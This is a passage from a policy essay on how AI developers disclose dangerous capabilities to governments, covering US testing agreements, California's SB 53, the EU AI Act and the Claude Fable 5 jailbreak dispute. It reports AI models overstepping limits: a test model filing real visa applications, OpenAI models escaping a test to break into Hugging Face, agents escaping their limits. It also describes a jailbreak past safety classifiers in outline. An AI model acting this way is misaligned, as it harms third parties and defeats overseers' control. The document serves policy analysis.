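But the exclusion exists for good reasons, and an AI agency could not simply drop it. Guerrero and Innes used data from 1989 to 2003 to compare American states that gave different degrees of legal protection to companies that audited themselves. Limited immunity from penalties tended to reduce toxic pollution, but sweeping immunity raised it because companies had less reason to prevent violations. A large reward for admitting to a very dangerous capability could similarly make developers less careful about creating one. An overseer could reduce this risk by rewarding the report while leaving the developer fully liable for any harm the model later causes. The reward would then have to outweigh the developer's fear that its report will be used against it in court.

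## Do present arrangements between AI developers and governments resemble the theory?

Developers and governments now deal with each other often, and much of what they do for each other is voluntary. But as of late 2026, no public arrangement rewards a developer according to how dangerous it says its model is. Governments mostly rely instead on testing models themselves, with the developers' permission, and on asking developers to report incidents, which tend to leave traces that others can find.

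Older proposals dealt more directly with findings that only the developer has. In 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al.) and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al.) called for channels for developers to warn governments early about dangerous capabilities.

### Voluntary arrangements

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models for the US government. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it has agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and has renegotiated the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI first made in 2024. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release.

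President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary scheme, which focuses on hacking. Officials had finished designing it by early August, on schedule, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that the scheme covers only closed models, which their developers tightly control. The government also announced a group in which developers and essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities, according to *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Claims Journal, 2026).

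Hardly anyone outside the companies knows the terms of the testing scheme. The White House told Fortune (2026) in August that it had no plans to publish them, so the public does not know which models the scheme covers or what results would cause concern. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that officials had shown the companies the final document at a meeting but had not let them photograph it, so the companies were working largely from memory. The document did not clearly define which models the scheme covered. One source said the government's attitude was that developers would know a new frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, when they made it.

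An informal agreement can be private, but both sides need to know what it requires. If a developer remembers that a certain test result leads to a short delay and an official remembers a long one, each may think the other has broken the agreement when neither has.

Of the present arrangements, the accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September looks most like a relational contract. It commits the companies to controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, though federal legislation may follow (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". As in the theory, no court will enforce the companies'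 promises. But the theory depends at least as much on the official's promise to respond with restraint, and the accord's reported terms contain no such promise.

The government's side is also changing. CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the administration's preferred name for AI. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) reported in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A developer may trust the people who test its model and still not know who will decide what to do about the results. As with turnover, an agreement with one official is worth less if another can set it aside.

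Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests advanced models and depends on developers' cooperation. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release, but it dropped that request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). So an outside government was able to interfere in a relationship that both parties apparently wanted to continue.

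### Compulsory reporting

In October the White House began describing incident reporting as an obligation. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications through the department's real website. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but looked for the real one when the practice form didn't load. The department processed none of the applications.

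The next day, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers had to disclose and remedy such incidents. But its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A later warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), was no more specific. The task force put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the reporting process. In mid-November he was still describing progress on the standards, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

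California has a firmer rule, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services the summaries of internal risk mentioned earlier. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

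A million-dollar penalty may do little to deter false statements. If only one in ten were discovered, the expected penalty would be $100,000, and a company could easily gain more than that by avoiding a week's delay to an important product. The definition of an incident is also narrow, largely limited to death, injury or a model that deceives its own developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Axios reports that state laws did not cover what happened.

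*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California's SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, so for now the state relies more on trusting companies than on checking their claims.

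The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies can choose to comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign it have two days to send a first report if their model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Before releasing a model, they also send the office a report on its risks, including their evaluation results. The Act lets the Commission request documents and run its own evaluations. Its timetable provided for fines from August 2026 of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

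These duties may already have had some effect. OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about the Hugging Face breach, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. But Hugging Face was the victim and had its own evidence, so the disclosure is weak evidence of how candid a company would be about something only it knew.

| Arrangement | Voluntary or compulsory? | What the developer provides | Can the recipient check it? |
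|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI testing agreements | Voluntary | Access before and after release | Yes, for dangers it can test |
| Testing under the June order | Voluntary, terms unpublished | Closed models for hacking tests | Yes, for hacking |
| September accord | Voluntary | Controls, monitoring and audits | Partly, through auditors |
| White House incident reporting | Described as compulsory, with no stated penalty | Security incidents | Often, afterwards |
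| British AISI testing | Voluntary | Early access to models | Yes, for dangers it can test |
| California's SB 53 | Compulsory | Risk plans, incidents and summaries of internal risk | Incidents often, summaries rarely |
| EU AI Act | Compulsory, with a voluntary code | Incidents and risk reports | Partly, through documents and evaluations |

Only the internal summaries in California and parts of the European risk reports come close to the reports in Kolotilin and Li's model. They describe what an AI system can do rather than what it has done, and an official may be unable to repeat the tests. But they are compulsory and earn no reward.

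Incident reports are incomplete even though outsiders can sometimes check them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI and other companies disclosed cases in which AI agents had escaped their limits. According to The Express Tribune, these disclosures often came weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found out. The companies may have spent some of that time investigating. Still, if they are slow to report incidents that outsiders can discover, it would be optimistic to expect them to promptly report what only they know.

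### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Fable's safeguards included classifiers to block requests that might help an attacker, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too.

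Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, or a way around these safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, it sent Anthropic an export-control directive on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

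The government cited national security as its reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Fortune (2026) also describes the concern as the possibility of bypassing the models' guardrails. The concern may have extended beyond Anthropic, since the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

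Anthropic complied but disagreed. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that if recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak became the general standard, it would essentially stop all new releases. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

The two sides then negotiated. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable, which returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

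Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The statement gave no technical reason for the change. Most of the detail in this story comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor. The government may have had information it did not share, or it may have judged Fable by what the underlying model could do if someone found a better jailbreak.

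The case provides almost no evidence about whether developers report honestly, because Amazon made the discovery and Anthropic had said at the launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. An order about foreign nationals also took the product away from American customers, which shows how strict and imprecise a response can be.

Whether pooling is best with this government depends on how fast its response rises with severity, which one case can't show. If Anthropic is right that the finding was minor, the government may respond severely to mild and grave findings alike. Its response would then be strict but fairly flat, and exact reports would be best under the theory. If the finding was grave, the same directive is consistent with a steep response, which could favour pooling. The argument for vague reports therefore depends on how grave the finding was, which the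 two sides dispute.

The effect on future reporting is also unclear. A developer that expects a three-week suspension after admitting to a jailbreak has more reason to keep quiet. As in Case A, honest reporting requires larger payments when the overseer shows no restraint. But the developer gains less by keeping quiet if Amazon or another outsider is likely to tell the government anyway. It would gain even less if officials treated companies that came forward better than those exposed by others. The Fable case doesn't show whether they would.

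### What Anthropic offered

When the controls ended, Anthropic announced several commitments to the government:

- **Early access:** designated agencies can test its most capable models and their safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
- **Information:** it will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
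- **People and computing power:** it will set up teams to work on priorities it shares with the government, and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
- **Common standards:** it will help develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

A developer might back up its reports by transferring computing power and staff, among other things, and Anthropic could withdraw both. But in the theory the amount transferred depends on the report, and Anthropic's commitments do not vary with what it reports. A company with a dangerous model could make the same general offer, so the offer alone does not make any particular claim of safety more believable.

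The commitments could make reports more accurate because testers with early access and enough computing power can check a model's capabilities themselves. Their evidence reduces the need for payments but can also make it harder for the overseer to sustain its restraint.

It is unclear whether the commitments helped get the controls lifted. Anthropic says some of them continue nearly two years of joint work, and Fortune could not find out what the company had to do to satisfy the government. The commitments might have been part of a bargain, a way to avoid the next dispute, or what Anthropic already intended to do.

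### Severity levels and pooled categories

Developers' own safety policies already sort dangerous capabilities into broad levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two thresholds, "High" for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for those that could open up new ones. Axios describes OpenAI's Astra as the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels" for each kind of danger. The European code requires signatories to define risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

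A top level with no upper limit is like the report "above 0.65" in Case B, because a model that only just passes the threshold gets the same label as one far beyond it. However, these levels mainly determine which precautions the developer must take, whereas a pooled report limits what an overseer knows when she decides. Developers also publish test results alongside the label, and governments run their own tests, so an official who is told that a model is "Critical" usually has more information than the label.

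The levels are also coarse at the bottom, where, under the theory, reports should be precise. If the developer in Case B, with a leeway of 1.6, used three equally wide levels, the expected joint loss would be about 0.0054, slightly higher than the 0.0053 from exact reports and more than twice the 0.0022 from the best rule.

After the Fable case, Anthropic proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four questions:

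1. How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
2. For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
3. How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
4. How easily can someone find the technique?

Anthropic wants the scale to help developers decide what to fix first and to give governments a standard for when to act. In the theory's terms, the scale would mostly separate findings instead of pooling them. Anthropic objected to the directive because officials had treated a minor jailbreak as a serious one, and a scale that both sides accepted might have prevented that. Nothing suggests that Anthropic or anyone else designed these categories to restrain an overseer who knew too much.

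Jailbreaks are also easier to verify than most of the findings discussed so far, because anyone with the prompt and access to the model can try them. An overseer therefore does not have to take the developer's word that a jailbreak works. It is harder to judge how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, but the overseer can test other models to find out, as Anthropic did.

A single score could still hide important differences. Suppose each question gets up to ten points. A jailbreak that adds a lot of capability but is narrow, laborious and hard to find might score 9, 2, 2 and 3. One that adds little but is widely available online might score 2, 3, 3 and 8. Both total 16, although the first may require restricting the model and the second only a routine fix. Anthropic's proposal does not specify how to combine the scores. Giving the overseer all four would avoid this problem but make it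 impossible to pool the gravest cases.

### What could serve as a reward?

Legal protection is the most obvious reward a government could offer. At its November meeting, the White House task force discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences. The Express Tribune mentions no such offer to AI developers. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the government would not act as a liability shield for them. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quotes him as saying, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility."

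These positions are compatible because an agency could protect the report itself without excusing the harm. But one agency's promise would not bind the courts or the next administration. Protection set by law can also lapse if Congress does not renew it. For example, the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December 2026.

The government has other valuable favours to give. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that at the September signing, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres. His support must be worth a great deal to companies that need computing power, and he could withdraw it. But he offered it to the whole industry, so no company gets more of it by admitting to a dangerous capability.

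In the theory's terms, permission for a company to sell its model again, as the government gave with Fable, is a milder response to the same model rather than a reward. An official who offered that permission in return for a reassuring report would encourage the understatement that rewards are supposed to prevent.

### Which of the theory's conditions hold?

| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
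| The two sides expect to deal with each other repeatedly | Mostly met, though the officials and their powers are changing |
| The developer can see how the overseer responds | Met for public restrictions, unknown for secret ones |
| Both sides know which response each finding should bring | Missing in the Fable case |
| The developer wants more dangerous models restricted more | Probably met for Anthropic, unknown for others |
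| Payments or rewards vary with the report | Missing from every public arrangement |
| Graver findings never bring milder responses | Unknown |
| The overseer would lose more by breaking her word than by keeping it | Unknown |
| The overseer is highly responsive, as pooling requires | Unknown |

Anthropic's conduct is some evidence that the fourth condition holds. It limited access to the version of its model with fewer safeguards and tolerated customers' complaints that the other version was too strict. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. A company that cared only about the cost of restrictions would have had less reason to do any of this. Concern for its reputation or fear of regulation could also explain this conduct, and either motive would be enough for the theory.

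The developer's honesty depends on the sixth condition, which the Fable case casts doubt on. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, then similar capabilities led to a shutdown for one company and no action against others. A developer can't tell which report will serve it best if the response depends on something other than the finding. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the United States had shown it could stop a model but had not settled who should make that decision or what evidence should trigger it.

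Whether officials have enough to lose is harder to judge. They benefit from voluntary testing, and developers might offer less of it after a breach of trust. But the government showed in June that it could shut down a model without the developer's agreement, which makes it less dependent on goodwill. Legal duties to report reduce that dependence further, because a developer in California or the European Union cannot legally refuse to file as punishment for an overreaction. The developer could still file a vague report, and officials would have trouble telling whether it had done so if nobody else could test the capability.
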